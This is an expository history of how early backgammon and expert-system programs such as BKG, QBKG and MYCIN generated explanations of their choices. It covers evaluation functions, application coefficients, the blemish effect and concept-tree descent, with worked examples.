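# How early game-playing programs explained their own moves

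## What there was to explain in a game-playing program around 1980

In the 1980s and 1990s, a few game-playing programs could explain in English why they preferred one move to another. The best documented is QBKG, a backgammon program by David Ackley and the Carnegie-Mellon computer scientist Hans Berliner. *The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes how the program critiqued the possible moves in many kinds of position.

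These game-playing programs were only loosely "rule-based", a common label for the hand-built AI of that time, meaning programs whose knowledge consists of if-then rules. People put QBKG's knowledge in by hand, but as graded quantities, such as how safe a piece was or how strong a blockade was. Berliner and Ackley offered this as an alternative to rules that either apply or do not, and they compared the two approaches on explainability as well as competence.

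### How a program picked a move

A game-playing program starts with a move generator, a routine that lists every legal move in the current position. A chess program then looks ahead by trying each move on an internal board, listing the opponent's replies and its own answers to them, and so building a tree of possible continuations. One turn by one side is a ply. The tree soon becomes too large to follow to the end of the game, so at some depth the program stops and applies an evaluation function, a formula that gives a position a number based on its features, which are measurable properties such as where the king stands. The program then works back from those numbers, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself, and makes the move that leads to the best result.

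How far a program can look ahead depends on how fast the game tree branches. Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, estimated about 35 moves per position in chess and reported that a fast program could search six plies in the three minutes that tournament play allowed. Backgammon branches much faster because players roll dice every turn. Two dice can land in 36 ways, but their order doesn't matter, so there are 21 distinct rolls. A player can typically play each roll in about 20 ways, so Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, estimated about 400 branches per ply. Two plies therefore produce 160,000 positions in backgammon, compared with about 1,200 in chess. Berliner (1977), in *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, had earlier estimated about 40 plays per roll and more than 800 branches per ply.

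Berliner thought tree search impractical on either estimate. His program BKG, the predecessor of QBKG, generated the legal plays for the roll, evaluated the position each would produce, and made the play with the highest value. A chess program of the period evaluated hundreds of thousands of positions per move, so its designers left anything slow to compute out of the evaluation function. BKG evaluated perhaps twenty positions, so its evaluation function could do a long calculation on each.

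A chess program may prefer a move because of something it found five plies deep in its search that none of its features describes. Berliner gave this mixing of search with judgement as a reason for leaving chess, since he wanted to study evaluation by itself. In his backgammon program, BKG, the reasons for a move were entirely in the evaluation function, so there was no line of play to show as an explanation.

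### The backgammon needed to follow the examples

In backgammon, two players race 15 pieces each over 24 narrow triangles, called points. They move in opposite directions, each towards their own home board, the last six points of their route. A player rolls two dice and moves one piece by each number, or a single piece by both. A double gives four moves of that number instead of two. Once all 15 pieces are home, the player begins to take them off the board, and the first to remove them all wins. If the loser has not taken off any pieces, the win is called a gammon and counts double.

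Two or more pieces of one side on a point "make" that point, and the other side cannot land there. A piece alone on a point is a blot, and an opposing piece hits it by landing there. The blot then leaves the board and has to start again from the beginning, and its owner cannot move any other piece until it has re-entered. Several made points close together form a blockade, which traps the opposing pieces behind it. No piece can jump a blockade of six points in a row. Once the two sides' pieces have passed each other, neither side can hit or block the other, and the rest of the game is a race.

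These ideas became BKG's features, and a single feature could take a lot of work. The first version of BKG noted which pieces were blots and treated them all as equally likely to be hit. Berliner then made it check whether an enemy piece stood in front of the blot, and later how far away that piece was. By 1977 the calculation took up about seven pages of code and gave, among other things, the number of rolls out of 36 that would hit. For a blockade, BKG counted the rolls that would carry a piece past it.

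In the standard notation, 9/5 means that a piece moves from the 9 point to the 5 point.

### Rules that a program could read back

The most developed work on explanation around 1980 was in medicine. An expert system is a program that gives specialist-level advice. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* also requires that people be able to understand the program and easily add new knowledge to it. The main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base and an inference engine that applies the knowledge to a case.

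MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began in 1972, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Newell, in *Foreword*, called it the granddaddy of expert systems, though he said the Stanford group preferred to give that place to DENDRAL, its earlier program for identifying chemical structures. MYCIN's knowledge consisted largely of rules supplied by experts. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule carries a certainty factor of .8, a measure of strength that is not a probability.

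The inference engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules with conclusions about identity. The conditions of those rules became new goals, which led to further rules or to a question for the physician. The consultation therefore formed a tree, with goals as its nodes and rules as the links between them. MYCIN stored this tree during the consultation and recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed.

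*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces an exchange that shows this record in use. When MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts it has already established about the organism and prints the rule it is trying to apply: given those facts, an infection from outside the hospital would point strongly to one family of bacteria. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN goes up a level to explain that another rule uses the category to determine the organism's identity. When the physician then types HOW and the number of one of the established facts, MYCIN names the rule that supported it. The gram stain is at the bottom of the tree because the physician supplied it, so HOW gets the reply "You said so", with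 the number of the question.

TEIRESIAS, a companion program by Randall Davis, turned this into a general method, which Davis (1980) sets out in four steps in *Explanation*. The builder chooses the smallest operation worth reporting, which for MYCIN was the use of one rule. The program then logs every such operation. Next, the builder chooses a framework that will make the log understandable to a reader, here the tree of goals, and then writes a second program to interpret the log. The WHY command moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. A user who found single steps tedious could type WHY 4, and TEIRESIAS would compress roughly four tenths of the distance to the top of the tree into one answer. It measured that distance by certainty factors, so a rule that was true by definition added no distance.

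MYCIN produced its English explanations from sentence templates. Each of the 60 basic functions used to build its rules had a template, so a new rule built from the same functions needed no new text. Older explanation facilities relied on canned text. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes a 1972 program for acid-base disorders whose programmer had to foresee every question and write every answer in advance. MYCIN's answers came from the rules that produced its advice, and Davis put accuracy above every other aim for TEIRESIAS, and above the temptation to "dress things up just a bit".

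### Four things that people call explanation

MYCIN answers WHY by replaying a record of what it did. People also use "explanation" to mean at least three other things, and a single backgammon move is enough to show how they differ.

The move comes from the first game of an exhibition match in 1979, which BKG won against the reigning world champion. BKG was well ahead, rolled a 4 and a 2, and had to leave a blot somewhere. Berliner compares two ways of playing the roll:

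| Play | Blot left on | Rolls that hit it (of 36) | Pieces still on the 9 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/1, 4/2 | 5 point | 11 | two |
| 9/5, 9/7 | 7 point | 13 | none |

BKG chose 9/5, 9/7, which looks like the more dangerous play.

A trace of this decision, meaning a record of the program's steps, would list the legal plays, the value of every feature in each resulting position (including the 13 and the 11), the total for each play, and the play with the highest total. A programmer looking for an error would want this record. Anyone else would learn only that BKG made the play because it scored best. Davis gives nearly the same example of an empty explanation, a chess program that reports that it "picked the best choice".

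A justification gives grounds for thinking that the play is right. After 5/1, 4/2, the two pieces on the 9 point still have to come home. They will have to move soon, and because the nearest friendly point is a long way off, one of them will probably end up as a blot. BKG's play, 9/5, 9/7, allowed two extra hitting rolls immediately but removed that later risk. This reasoning is about backgammon and would hold whoever had made the play. One could strengthen it with evidence that had no part in the decision, for instance by playing out both positions many times and counting the wins, and Berliner used BKG for experiments of this kind. Here the justification is close to the cause of the play, since BKG had functions for future risk as well as present risk. But a program with a badly set weight might find the same play by accident, and the justification would be just as good. Swartout (1983),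 in *XPLAIN*, made this distinction for expert systems, arguing that a translation of the code or the trace into English can describe what a program does but typically cannot tell the user why that is reasonable.

Berliner's own account of the move in *Scientific American* is a commentary, written for a human reader. He writes that BKG "understands" that it has taken the greater present risk, though the program had only a count of hitting rolls and the values of some other functions. He adds that any expert should find the play without thinking. A commentator picks out what the audience will care about, brings in outside comparisons, and needs no access to the program. A commentary can therefore be instructive and still score low on faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation matches what determined the choice. Some later expert systems separated explanation from problem-solving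 by design. In what Lacave and Díez call reconstructive explanation, the two are independent tasks, and the explanation may include arguments that played no part in the solving.

The remaining sense is the answer to a contrastive question, one of the form "why this move rather than that one?" An answer comparing 9/5, 9/7 with 5/1, 4/2 can leave out everything the two resulting positions have in common. It need only say that the first play gives the opponent two more hitting rolls immediately, while the second leaves two pieces stranded later. The answer depends on the alternative. Compared with a third play that left a blot open to 20 rolls, BKG's choice would be the cautious one, and its low immediate risk would become a reason in its favor. MYCIN could answer a related question. Scott and colleagues describe how, when asked why it had not made a particular decision, it reported what had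 kept it from using the rules that would have led there. But Davis points out that a user's WHY might also mean "why did you ask about that instead of" something else, and grants that this is a valid question his framework could not answer. This limitation matters more in a game than in a medical consultation, because choosing a move means comparing it with the others.

### Reading back a number

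A MYCIN rule states its conditions and conclusion in medical vocabulary, so a physician can read it and agree or disagree. BKG gives each play a single number. Suppose the two plays above had scored 61 and 58. The difference of 3 would combine everything the function measures, including hitting chances, future exposure, blockades and the race. Some of these favor opposite plays, and no single line of the arithmetic is the reason for the move. By 1980 BKG had about 30 such functions, and the weight of each changed with the position.

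Davis doubted that it would help for the builder to print all the arithmetic. He wrote that his method had no obvious application to mainly numeric programs. A replay of the calculations for a complex electrical network, for example, would explain little of the reasoning and teach little physics, because the reader would have to supply the meaning of each step. He also warned that nobody could yet add an explanation facility to a finished system, so the designer had to plan for it from the start.

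Berliner's *Scientific American* article shows what he wanted instead through an imaginary conversation with a future version of BKG. The player picks questions from a list, and the program composes answers from its own knowledge and the position on the board. When the player asks what the advantage consists of, the program names only the lead in the race. It describes a blockade as "moderately strong" when asked about its strength. BKG could already calculate a value for each of these, but it could not yet decide which values to mention or how large a number had to be to count as "moderately strong".

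## Choosing a move by smooth numerical judgement

Berliner started BKG in 1974 and rebuilt its evaluation function twice before he reached the design that QBKG was meant to explain. Both earlier designs made mistakes because of how they combined features, not because of the features themselves.

### From one formula to separate classes

Until the end of 1976, BKG used a linear polynomial for every position in which the two sides were still in contact. A linear polynomial multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

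V = c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + … + cₙFₙ

Here V is the value of the position, each F is a feature such as blot danger, and each c is a constant. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, found this formula good enough while he was still inventing features. Its weakness is that a constant can only express how much a feature matters on average. A blockade is worth a great deal while enemy pieces are behind it and nothing once they have got past. Berliner's example is that an orange may be worth two apples in most years, but not when oranges are plentiful and apples are scarce.

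He therefore divided positions into classes and gave each class its own polynomial. Play improved, but the program began making a new kind of mistake at the borders between classes. Two positions on either side of a border could be almost equally good but have very different values, because the values came from different polynomials. In one of Berliner's examples, a player who has rolled a 6 and a 5 can either run the last two pieces out of enemy territory, which turns the game into a pure race, or move two other pieces and stay in contact. BKG could compare two racing plays or two contact plays, but it had trouble comparing a racing play with a contact play.

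BKG's mistakes followed a pattern. If the normal way into the next class led through a temporary danger, BKG stayed in its current class unless it had no safe alternative. It also tended to keep enemy pieces trapped when it should have let them go and entered a race that favored it.

Berliner tried two repairs. He first added functions that applied only when a play crossed a border, so the same position could get two different values depending on the position it was reached from. He found this very hard to work with. He then used each class's polynomial only to pick the best play within that class, and compared those plays by their expectation, the average number of points a player stands to gain. If White wins 66% of the time, wins a gammon 2%, loses 30% and loses a gammon 2%, the expectation is 0.66 + 0.04 − 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.36. With this repair only partly in place, BKG solved nine textbook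 problems that it had previously missed. The hard part was estimating the winning chances well in complicated positions, which the method requires.

### Smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients

SNAC got rid of the classes. Berliner (1979), in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, went back to a single formula but let the weights vary:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

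Each F is again a function of the features. Each A is now typically an application coefficient, which the program computes from the position and which changes slowly during the game.

The formula is nonlinear because it multiplies one variable by another, so the importance of a feature depends on what else is on the board. Berliner saw two dangers in this, volatility and what he called the suicide construction. As an example of volatility, if two variables each run from 0 to 50, their product runs from 0 to 2,500, and that single term can outweigh all the others. To illustrate the second danger, suppose a program has to minimize suffering, S = I × D, where I is the intensity of pain and D its duration. If the pain is severe and hard to relieve, the easiest way to reduce S is to bring D to zero by ending the patient's life. This can happen even if another term puts a high value on staying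 alive.

Application coefficients protect against volatility by changing slowly. A coefficient hardly changes during one play, so BKG weighed all its candidate plays in nearly the same way and could gain little by manipulating a weight. Over many turns, the same coefficient could change a great deal. Berliner also used a stricter version, the frozen variable, which the program computes once from the position before the move and holds fixed for every candidate. Freezing D removes the suicide construction, but the formula then no longer reflects any change in D caused by the move itself.

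Berliner found that a game has dozens of useful features but no more than about six application coefficients. For chess, he lists the stage of the game, how far ahead the leading side is (the difference between the two scores divided by their sum), and how easy the position is to win. He says backgammon has similar ones.

A coefficient can also turn a program away from a goal that it has nearly reached. Berliner, in *Making Judgments* (1980), pictures the value of a goal as a semicircular hill, x² + y² = C². He then multiplies y² by a coefficient A, which starts at 1 and grows as the program climbs. This lowers the summit from C to C/√A, so other goals become relatively more valuable, and the program starts on them before reaching the first.

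### The blemish effect

Smoothness, the remaining part of SNAC, means that a small change in a position should never cause a sudden jump in its value. Berliner gives an example from chess, where a king is safest in a corner during the middlegame but should move to the center and become active in the endgame. Suppose a program treats a position as an endgame once the material on the board falls below some threshold. In Berliner's diagram, one more exchange of pieces will cross that threshold. White's king is sheltered and Black's is in the center, so White's king is better placed by middlegame standards but worse placed by endgame standards. The program, playing White, moves its rook away to avoid the exchange. This makes Black's rook stronger and doesn't prevent the endgame.

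A hypothetical example shows why the program does this. Suppose White's cornered king is worth 30 points in the middlegame and −30 in the endgame. If the program switches from one to the other in a single step, the exchange that triggers the switch lowers White's score by 60 points, so a rook move that actually weakens the position by 20 points looks better. If the program instead makes the change in ten equal steps, one for each exchange, the exchange lowers the score by only 6 points, and the program can see that the rook move is worse.

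Berliner named this fault the blemish effect. When an evaluation function has a jump, the program rushes to cross it if the value is higher on the far side and delays crossing if the value is lower. He saw this in older versions of BKG and suspected it in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, a famous early learning program that had not improved when Samuel gave it nonlinear terms. Samuel had reduced wide-ranging variables to a few values, in some cases only 0 and 1, and each change of value made a jump. Berliner reported no test of this conjecture on Samuel's program. He did find that the exact shape of the smooth transition made little difference.

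Chess programmers later made the same repair standard. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Tapered Eval* gives the version in an engine called Fruit, which scores every position once as a middlegame and once as an endgame and then blends the two:

value = (middlegame × (256 − phase) + endgame × phase) / 256

The phase rises from 0, with all the pieces on the board, to 256, with only kings and pawns left.

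### The case against all-or-none rules

Berliner thought much of AI had the same fault. In *Making Judgments* he starts from a syllogism. The more friends a person has, the happier he is; John has more friends than Fred; therefore John is happier than Fred. Then he adds that money also makes people happier, and that Fred has more of it than John. The premises now lead to two contradictory conclusions, and rewriting them in formal logic does not help.

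A programmer could rule that one man is happier only if he is ahead on every count, or on most counts. Neither rule settles this case. Berliner then supplies amounts: John has 25 friends and Fred has 20, while Fred has $20,000 and John has $500. He says most people would now call Fred the happier man. But counting leads ignores that John's lead in friends is small and Fred's lead in money is enormous. The programmer can add many more rules with compound conditions, or define degrees of difference and add them up, which is nearly an evaluation function.

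Berliner also argued that an expert system needs more and more rules, because becoming an expert means distinguishing cases that one used to treat alike. As rules are added, the right one gets harder to find, several may match at once, and new rules interfere with old ones in unintended ways. He objected as well to dividing continuous quantities into categories too early. If a planning program distinguishes only "day" and "night", and day is better, it may stop a moment before nightfall and approve the plan.

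He wrote that SNAC trivially solves the happiness problem in all its forms. That is true of the arithmetic, but the premises don't specify how many friends are worth a thousand dollars, so whoever writes the function has to supply that rate. If the rate is wrong, the function still returns an answer with no sign of the error, whereas the rules at least produce a contradiction that someone can see.

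The best argument for discrete systems is that they consist of separate pieces that people can read. A builder can add or remove one MYCIN rule, and the program can print that rule as its reason. In 1977 Berliner himself counted it as an advantage of his separate classes that knowledge stayed local and was easy to modify. In a SNAC formula every term enters every comparison, so a change to one weight can reverse a choice in a position the programmer never considered. The sharp borders that cause the blemish effect also make moves easier to explain. "This is an endgame, so the king belongs in the center" follows directly from a yes-or-no switch. If a position is six-tenths of an endgame, the same reason applies only in part, which is harder to put into words.

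The rule-based systems also made some use of degrees, as MYCIN's certainty factors show. Berliner limited his own claim, since he expected reasoning to gradually take over from judgement as variables become more discrete and the criteria for success more obvious.

### How well BKG played

Berliner compared BKG 8.0, his best program before SNAC, with the versions that followed:

| Test | BKG 8.0 (without SNAC) | BKG 9.5 to 9.8 (with SNAC) |
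|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems solved | 45% | 66% |
| Points won against the best commercial machine | 56% | 78% |
| Points won against each other | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Matches against people (won–lost) | 0–2 | 3–1 |

The textbook result is stronger than it looks, because Berliner had used those problems to set some of BKG 8.0's parameters but had not used them to tune BKG 9.7. The 78% comes from 100 games played by BKG 9.5, which was considerably weaker than its successors. Berliner gave slightly different figures elsewhere, 61.1% and 64%, for the contest between old and new versions, but even a 60% share is a very large edge in backgammon. There were too few matches against people to draw much from the results.

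SNAC's share of the gain is less certain, because the later versions also contained 15 to 20% more information about backgammon. Berliner argued that the added knowledge could not explain the difference. He pointed out that textbook problems tend to come in pairs of similar positions that need different plays, and that a program whose weights change smoothly is better placed to get both right. But he reported no test of SNAC with only the old knowledge, which would have separated the two causes.

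The exhibition match against Luigi Villa took place in Monte Carlo on July 15, 1979, the day after Villa had become world champion. The purse was $5,000, and the first to reach seven points would win. Backgammon players can raise the stakes during a game by offering to double them. The opponent must either accept or concede the game at the current stake. BKG 9.8 won four of the five games and, with doubling, won the match 7–1.

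Berliner was cautious about what BKG's win over Villa proved, and told Villa that they both knew who was really the better player. He thought a good intermediate player would win such a short match against a world-class opponent about a third of the time. BKG had the better dice. In the third game it accepted a double that it should have declined, and it recovered only because Villa then rolled badly. Near the end of the last game it had about a 20% chance of winning when it rolled the double 6 that won the match. Berliner later analysed the games and found that BKG had missed the best play in eight of 73 unforced situations, though only one of these mistakes caused it any trouble.

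Other players were more critical of the program. Woolsey and Goulding (1982), in *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon*, called BKG's performance surprisingly good on the whole but picked out two bad plays. In one, BKG rolled a 4 and a 2 and played 5/3, 5/1, which left a tidy position with no blots. But on the next turn, any roll with a 5 or a 6 but no 2 would have forced it to break up one of two important points. Woolsey and Goulding blamed the lack of look-ahead. BKG did have functions for future risk, but they may not have covered this kind. Either way, an explanation built from BKG's functions could not have mentioned a danger that none of them measured.

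Berliner's praise of individual plays also needs some caution. In the last game, BKG used a double 2 to abandon its defensive position and run for home, which Berliner offered as evidence of its grasp of strategy. In a 1991 online discussion, Marty Storer called the play a blunder. He suspected that the experts present had admired it because it helped in a race that BKG then won by throwing several doubles. Storer's post gives no analysis of the position, so it is unclear whether he was right, but a plausible reason and a win are both weak evidence that a play was correct.

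### The 5-1 move

The play that Berliner analyzed most closely came earlier in the same game. BKG was playing a back game, a defensive strategy in which a player holds two points in the opponent's home board and waits to hit a piece late, as the opponent brings the rest home. To profit from such a hit, the player must still have enough pieces far back to trap the piece. Players in a back game may therefore be glad to have one of their own blots hit, since this slows their advance. BKG might also be able to contain the one piece Villa still had in BKG's home board.

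BKG rolled a 5 and a 1 and had 28 legal plays. Its four highest totals were:

| Play | Total | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|
| 13/8, 3/2 | 687 | 0 |
| 10/5, 3/2 | 682 | 5 |
| 13/8, 10/9 | 672 | 15 |
| 13/7 | 667 | 20 |

The watching experts mostly suggested the third or the fourth. None of them found BKG's choice, which broke up part of a blockade that it had taken many turns to build. Berliner explains the choice by comparing it with the third play on the list. Both plays include 13/8, so the comparison comes down to whether to play the 1 as 3/2 or as 10/9. He lists six terms on which they differed:

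| Term | 13/8, 3/2 | 13/8, 10/9 | Difference | Berliner's comment, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the enemy piece | 177 | 131 | +46 | Makes its escape harder |
| Home board | 96 | 110 | −14 | Breaks up a made point |
| Attack | 37 | 21 | +16 | The best attacking play |
| Defensive situation | 246 | 260 | −14 | Slows the opponent, which could hurt the back game |
| Long-term position | −2 | 11 | −13 | Puts a piece too far forward, on the 2 point |
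| Safety | −12 | −4 | −8 | Riskier, but the defense is secure |

The six differences add up to 13, but the totals of 687 and 672 differ by 15. Berliner does not explain the gap. It could come from rounding, or a small term may be missing from the list.

The table shows that the decision was close. The four disadvantages total 49 points, so the 46 points for containment would not have been enough without the 16 for attack. The table also shows the effect of the application coefficients. BKG's choice left two blots in its home board but lost only 8 points for safety compared with the alternative. Berliner says that without an established back game, the safety term would have outweighed the attack term and BKG would not have made the play.

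He turns this arithmetic into an explanation in several steps. He picks an alternative that people had favored, drops every term on which the two plays agree, and sorts the rest into advantages and disadvantages. For most of these terms, he notes when they matter; containment, for instance, is always desirable unless one is far ahead and the game is nearly over. He then concludes in one sentence that better containment and attack counted for more than a weaker home board, a temporary slowing of the opponent, a long-term weakness and less safety. For the comparison with the second play, where the totals differ by only 5, he gives one reason: the attack is "slightly stronger".

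In 1980 Berliner did this procedure by hand, using his own judgement to choose the differences and the words for them. QBKG later automated it.

He also argued more generally that the play gave BKG two ways to win, since the attack might succeed and, if it failed, the pieces sent back would strengthen the back game. This is a good backgammon argument, but it justifies the play better than it describes how BKG chose it, because none of the six differences records a gain for the back game. The defensive term counts 14 points against the play, and the risk of being hit also counts against it, although by a reduced amount.

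By then Berliner was already planning to have the program explain its own moves. In *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* (Bishop, 1979), he promised that the next version would converse with its users and point out their errors. *Making Judgments* ends by reporting that work had begun on making BKG interpret its own functions so that it could explain its actions. Berliner hoped that BKG would eventually sort its failures by type and correct the functions responsible.

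## The concept tree: finding which differences matter

Berliner explained the 5-1 move by picking out the terms on which two plays differed. QBKG had to do this by itself, for a wide variety of positions. According to *Candidate Evaluation* (Mitri, 1992), a dissertation about programs that score and rank options, Berliner and Ackley saw two tasks in this. The program had to separate the knowledge relevant to a question from the rest of its knowledge, and it had to decide when a quantitative difference was large enough to describe as a qualitative one. QBKG used the tree structure of its evaluation function for the first task and thresholds for the second, to determine which differences were "significant".

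To explain why one move was better than another, QBKG applied the same evaluation function to the positions that the two moves would produce and compared the results.

Other programs of the 1980s compared numbers in a similar way. *Self-Explanatory Financial Planning Models* (Kosy and Wise, 1984) opens with a company president who is concerned about the results for 1973 even though sales rose 20% over 1972. Here the comparison is between two years of a business, and a financial model's equations replace the evaluation function. Kosy and Wise treated those equations as a kind of knowledge base from which a program could generate explanations. A comparison only has to account for the difference between two results, whereas Davis's approach replayed a whole calculation.

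### From the board to a single value

The bottom level of QBKG's tree held primitive observations, which the program read or counted directly from the board, such as the number of rolls that would hit a blot. QBKG combined these observations into concepts, such as the safety of a side's pieces, and combined those into broader concepts. As it moved up the tree, the program could multiply a concept by an application coefficient. The concepts near the top, called collections, were so broad that a player would learn little from their names alone. QBKG finally combined everything into a single value, called Heur, which it used to rank the moves.

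The explanations therefore came from the same numbers as the choice, unlike in the usual game-playing program of the time. *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987), which proposes a program to justify choices made by a weighted formula, calls most evaluation functions "black boxes". It favors explicit models of choice, in which the options correspond to things in the real task, and the program represents the factors behind a choice separately and combines them according to some theory of choice.

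QBKG's tree clearly meets Klein's requirement for separate factors, because every concept has its own place and its own value. Whether the tree has a theory of choice in Klein's sense is less clear, because SNAC left the builder to set the relative weights of the concepts. The tree could show a user which weights the program had applied, but not the reasons for them.

### The descent through the tree

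The difference of a concept is its value for the better-rated move minus its value for the other move:

ΔC = C(better-rated move) − C(other move)

Heur's difference is never negative, because Heur determines which move is rated better. If higher values are better, a positive difference lower in the tree is an advantage of the better-rated move, and a negative one is a drawback. When a concept is the sum of the concepts below it, its difference is the sum of their differences.

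QBKG looked for something to talk about by working down from the top:

1. Start at Heur.
2. Compare the two moves on the concepts immediately below, and ignore small differences.
3. If only one significant difference is left, go down to the concepts beneath it and compare the moves again.
4. When more than one significant difference appears, mention those concepts.
5. If a concept just mentioned is a collection, open it and describe the significant differences inside.
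6. If the user asks for more about a topic, repeat the procedure from that topic.

The third step keeps the program from stopping too early. If one broad concept accounts for nearly all the difference between two moves, naming it adds little to the statement that one move is better. Mitri notes that explanations from high in QBKG's tree tended to be broad and unfocused, while those from lower down were narrow and detailed. The program moves down the tree until it reaches the first level where the two moves differ in more than one important way, which is often where a player would see a trade-off.

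### A small invented tree

The concepts and numbers below are illustrative and do not come from QBKG. Play A is the better-rated move, and a difference counts as significant if it is at least 5 points in either direction. Each concept's value is the sum of the values indented beneath it, except for present risk, which is −2 times the number of rolls that hit. The 2 is an application coefficient and is the same for both plays.

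| Concept | Play A | Play B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heur | 180 | 156 | +24 |
| – Race | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| – Contact | 120 | 95 | +25 |
| – – Blocking (a collection) | 150 | 114 | +36 |
| – – – Containment of enemy pieces | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| – – – Home board | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| – – Safety | −30 | −19 | −11 |
| – – – Present risk | −26 | −6 | −20 |
| – – – Future risk | −4 | −13 | +9 |

Below Heur, the race differs by only 1 point, so the program ignores it. Contact is the only significant difference, and the program goes down a level without mentioning it. There it finds two significant differences and mentions both. Play A is better at blocking (+36) but less safe (−11). Because blocking is a collection, the program examines its parts and finds that the advantage comes mostly from containment of the enemy pieces, with a little from the home board.

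If the user then asks about safety, the program starts again from that concept and finds that Play A has a drawback of 20 points for present risk and an advantage of 9 for future risk. Play A is therefore more dangerous on the next roll but safer afterwards. The primitive observations below present risk show that 13 rolls hit after Play A and only 3 after Play B.

The program never mentions the race or the overall strength of either side's position. A full listing of the tree would have contained both.

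### Why not simply list the biggest differences?

A simpler program could ignore the tree, sort the bottom-level differences by size and print the largest few. Klein's proposal gives some reasons for preferring a hierarchy. His example comes from a computer center where a huge file is waiting for a broken printer and filling up the system's storage. An operator can copy the file to tape, print it on another machine, delete it, or choose one of several other remedies. Klein imagines a program that justifies copying to tape by printing a formula:

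V = 0.2v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.1v₃ + 0.3v₄

The four terms stand for the operator's extra time, the extra delay, the user's extra time and the extra cost of materials. Klein objects that this explanation mentions every factor, although probably only one or a few separate the chosen remedy from its closest alternatives. For instance, copying the file and deleting it both use little material, so cost hardly helps to choose between them. He also objects that the formula refers only to the most detailed factors. Delay and the user's extra time are both parts of user satisfaction, and it might be enough to mention user satisfaction alone.

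Klein had some evidence that people leave reasons out. He collected conversations in which computer operators justified their choices, and he reported that these conversations clearly refuted a claim behind BLAH, an earlier explanation program. The claim was that every reason for a decision belongs in its explanation. The operators were not playing backgammon, and Klein used their conversations for a preliminary design rather than to test QBKG, but the finding supports the general idea of filtering reasons by importance.

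A tree can also reveal differences that a sorted list misses. Suppose ten features of a blockade each favor one move by 3 points, and the program ignores differences below 5. If it examines the features one at a time, it finds nothing to report. In a tree, they add up to a 30-point difference in the blockade as a whole, which the program can mention. It can't give a more specific reason, because no single feature accounts for much of the difference, but "the blockade is better" is the right level of detail here.

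### Differences that cancel

The descent works well if every important difference produces a large change in some concept higher up. This fails when large differences of opposite sign lie under the same parent.

Suppose one play scores 40 points higher than another for its blockade and 40 points lower for its home board, and both concepts belong to a broader one called structure. The difference in structure is then 0. If the first play is also 6 points better in the race, the total difference is 6. The program treats structure as insignificant and mentions only the slight lead in the race, so its explanation leaves out the large differences in formation that a player would see on the board.

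The omission is hard to defend on the grounds that the race decided the matter, because the choice depended just as much on the blockade. Without the 6 points from the race, the two plays would be equal, and without the 40-point gain in the blockade, the chosen play would be 34 points worse than its rival. A small change in the blockade's value would have affected the choice as much as the same change in the race's. The omission also matters for teaching. A player who preferred the other move may have noticed what it did for the home board and overlooked the blockade, so he needs to hear about both differences.

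Whether such a pair disappears depends on how the builder grouped the concepts. Berliner's six differences for the 5-1 move make this concrete. The following groupings are invented, but both use all six of his numbers and give the same total of 13:

| Grouping | Pair of concepts | Combined difference |
|---|---|---|
| One | Containment (+46) and safety (−8) | +38 |
| One | Attack (+16) and home board (−14) | +2 |
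| One | Defensive situation (−14) and long-term position (−13) | −27 |
| Two | Containment (+46) and attack (+16) | +62 |
| Two | Home board (−14) and defensive situation (−14) | −28 |
| Two | Long-term position (−13) and safety (−8) | −21 |

With a threshold of 10 points, a program using grouping one would leave attack and home board out of its explanation, even though BKG's choice depended on the attack. With grouping two, the program would mention the pair that contains attack. Both trees would produce the same moves, because they add up the same numbers, but different explanations. Good play therefore can't show that a tree is well arranged for explanation. The builder has to group concepts that a player would also think of together, and even then opposite differences may cancel.

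Differences can cancel out even in a sensible grouping like the one in Klein's example. He divides user satisfaction into the extra delay and the match between the paper the user requested and the paper the user gets. Copying the file to tape delays the printout by about 34 minutes but produces it on the right paper. Printing it on a slower machine delays it by 10 minutes but uses poorer paper, which Klein rates at 0.8, compared with 1 for the right paper. If the shorter delay exactly makes up for the poorer paper, the two options give equal user satisfaction, and an explanation that stops at that level will leave out both of the differences the user is likely to notice.

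Cancellation is common in close decisions, because large advantages and drawbacks often nearly balance in them. It can happen even at the top of the tree. BKG's best two plays in the 5-1 position were only 5 points apart. A program that stopped whenever Heur's difference was small would explain little about such a pair, although these are the choices that players argue about. One possible repair is to add up the absolute values of the child differences, which gives 80 for the blockade and the home board, where the net difference is 0. The program would then examine the child concepts whenever this total was much larger than the net difference. Its explanations would be longer, and it would again need a way to leave things out.

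### When the coefficient changes between the moves

Application coefficients cause a different problem. Suppose a concept F contributes A × F to its parent, where A is an application coefficient, and that a higher F is better. For the better-rated move, A is 3 and F is 5. For the other move, A is 2 and F is 6:

| | Coefficient A | Concept F | Contribution A × F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-rated move | 3 | 5 | 15 |
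| Other move | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Difference | +1 | −1 | +3 |

F contributes 3 points more for the better-rated move, although F itself is worse. If F measures the strength of a blockade, a program that interprets the +3 as a stronger blockade will give a false explanation. The blockade is weaker but counts for more because the move has changed the kind of position.

To describe this correctly, the program has to divide the 3 points between the two changes. If F falls from 6 to 5 first, while the coefficient is still 2, the contribution drops by 2, and raising the coefficient to 3 then adds 5. If the coefficient changes first, the contribution rises by 6 and then falls by 3. Both calculations end at +3 but attribute different amounts to each change. Averaging them gives −2.5 for the concept and +5.5 for the coefficient. Averaging is reasonable, but nothing in the evaluation function requires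 it.

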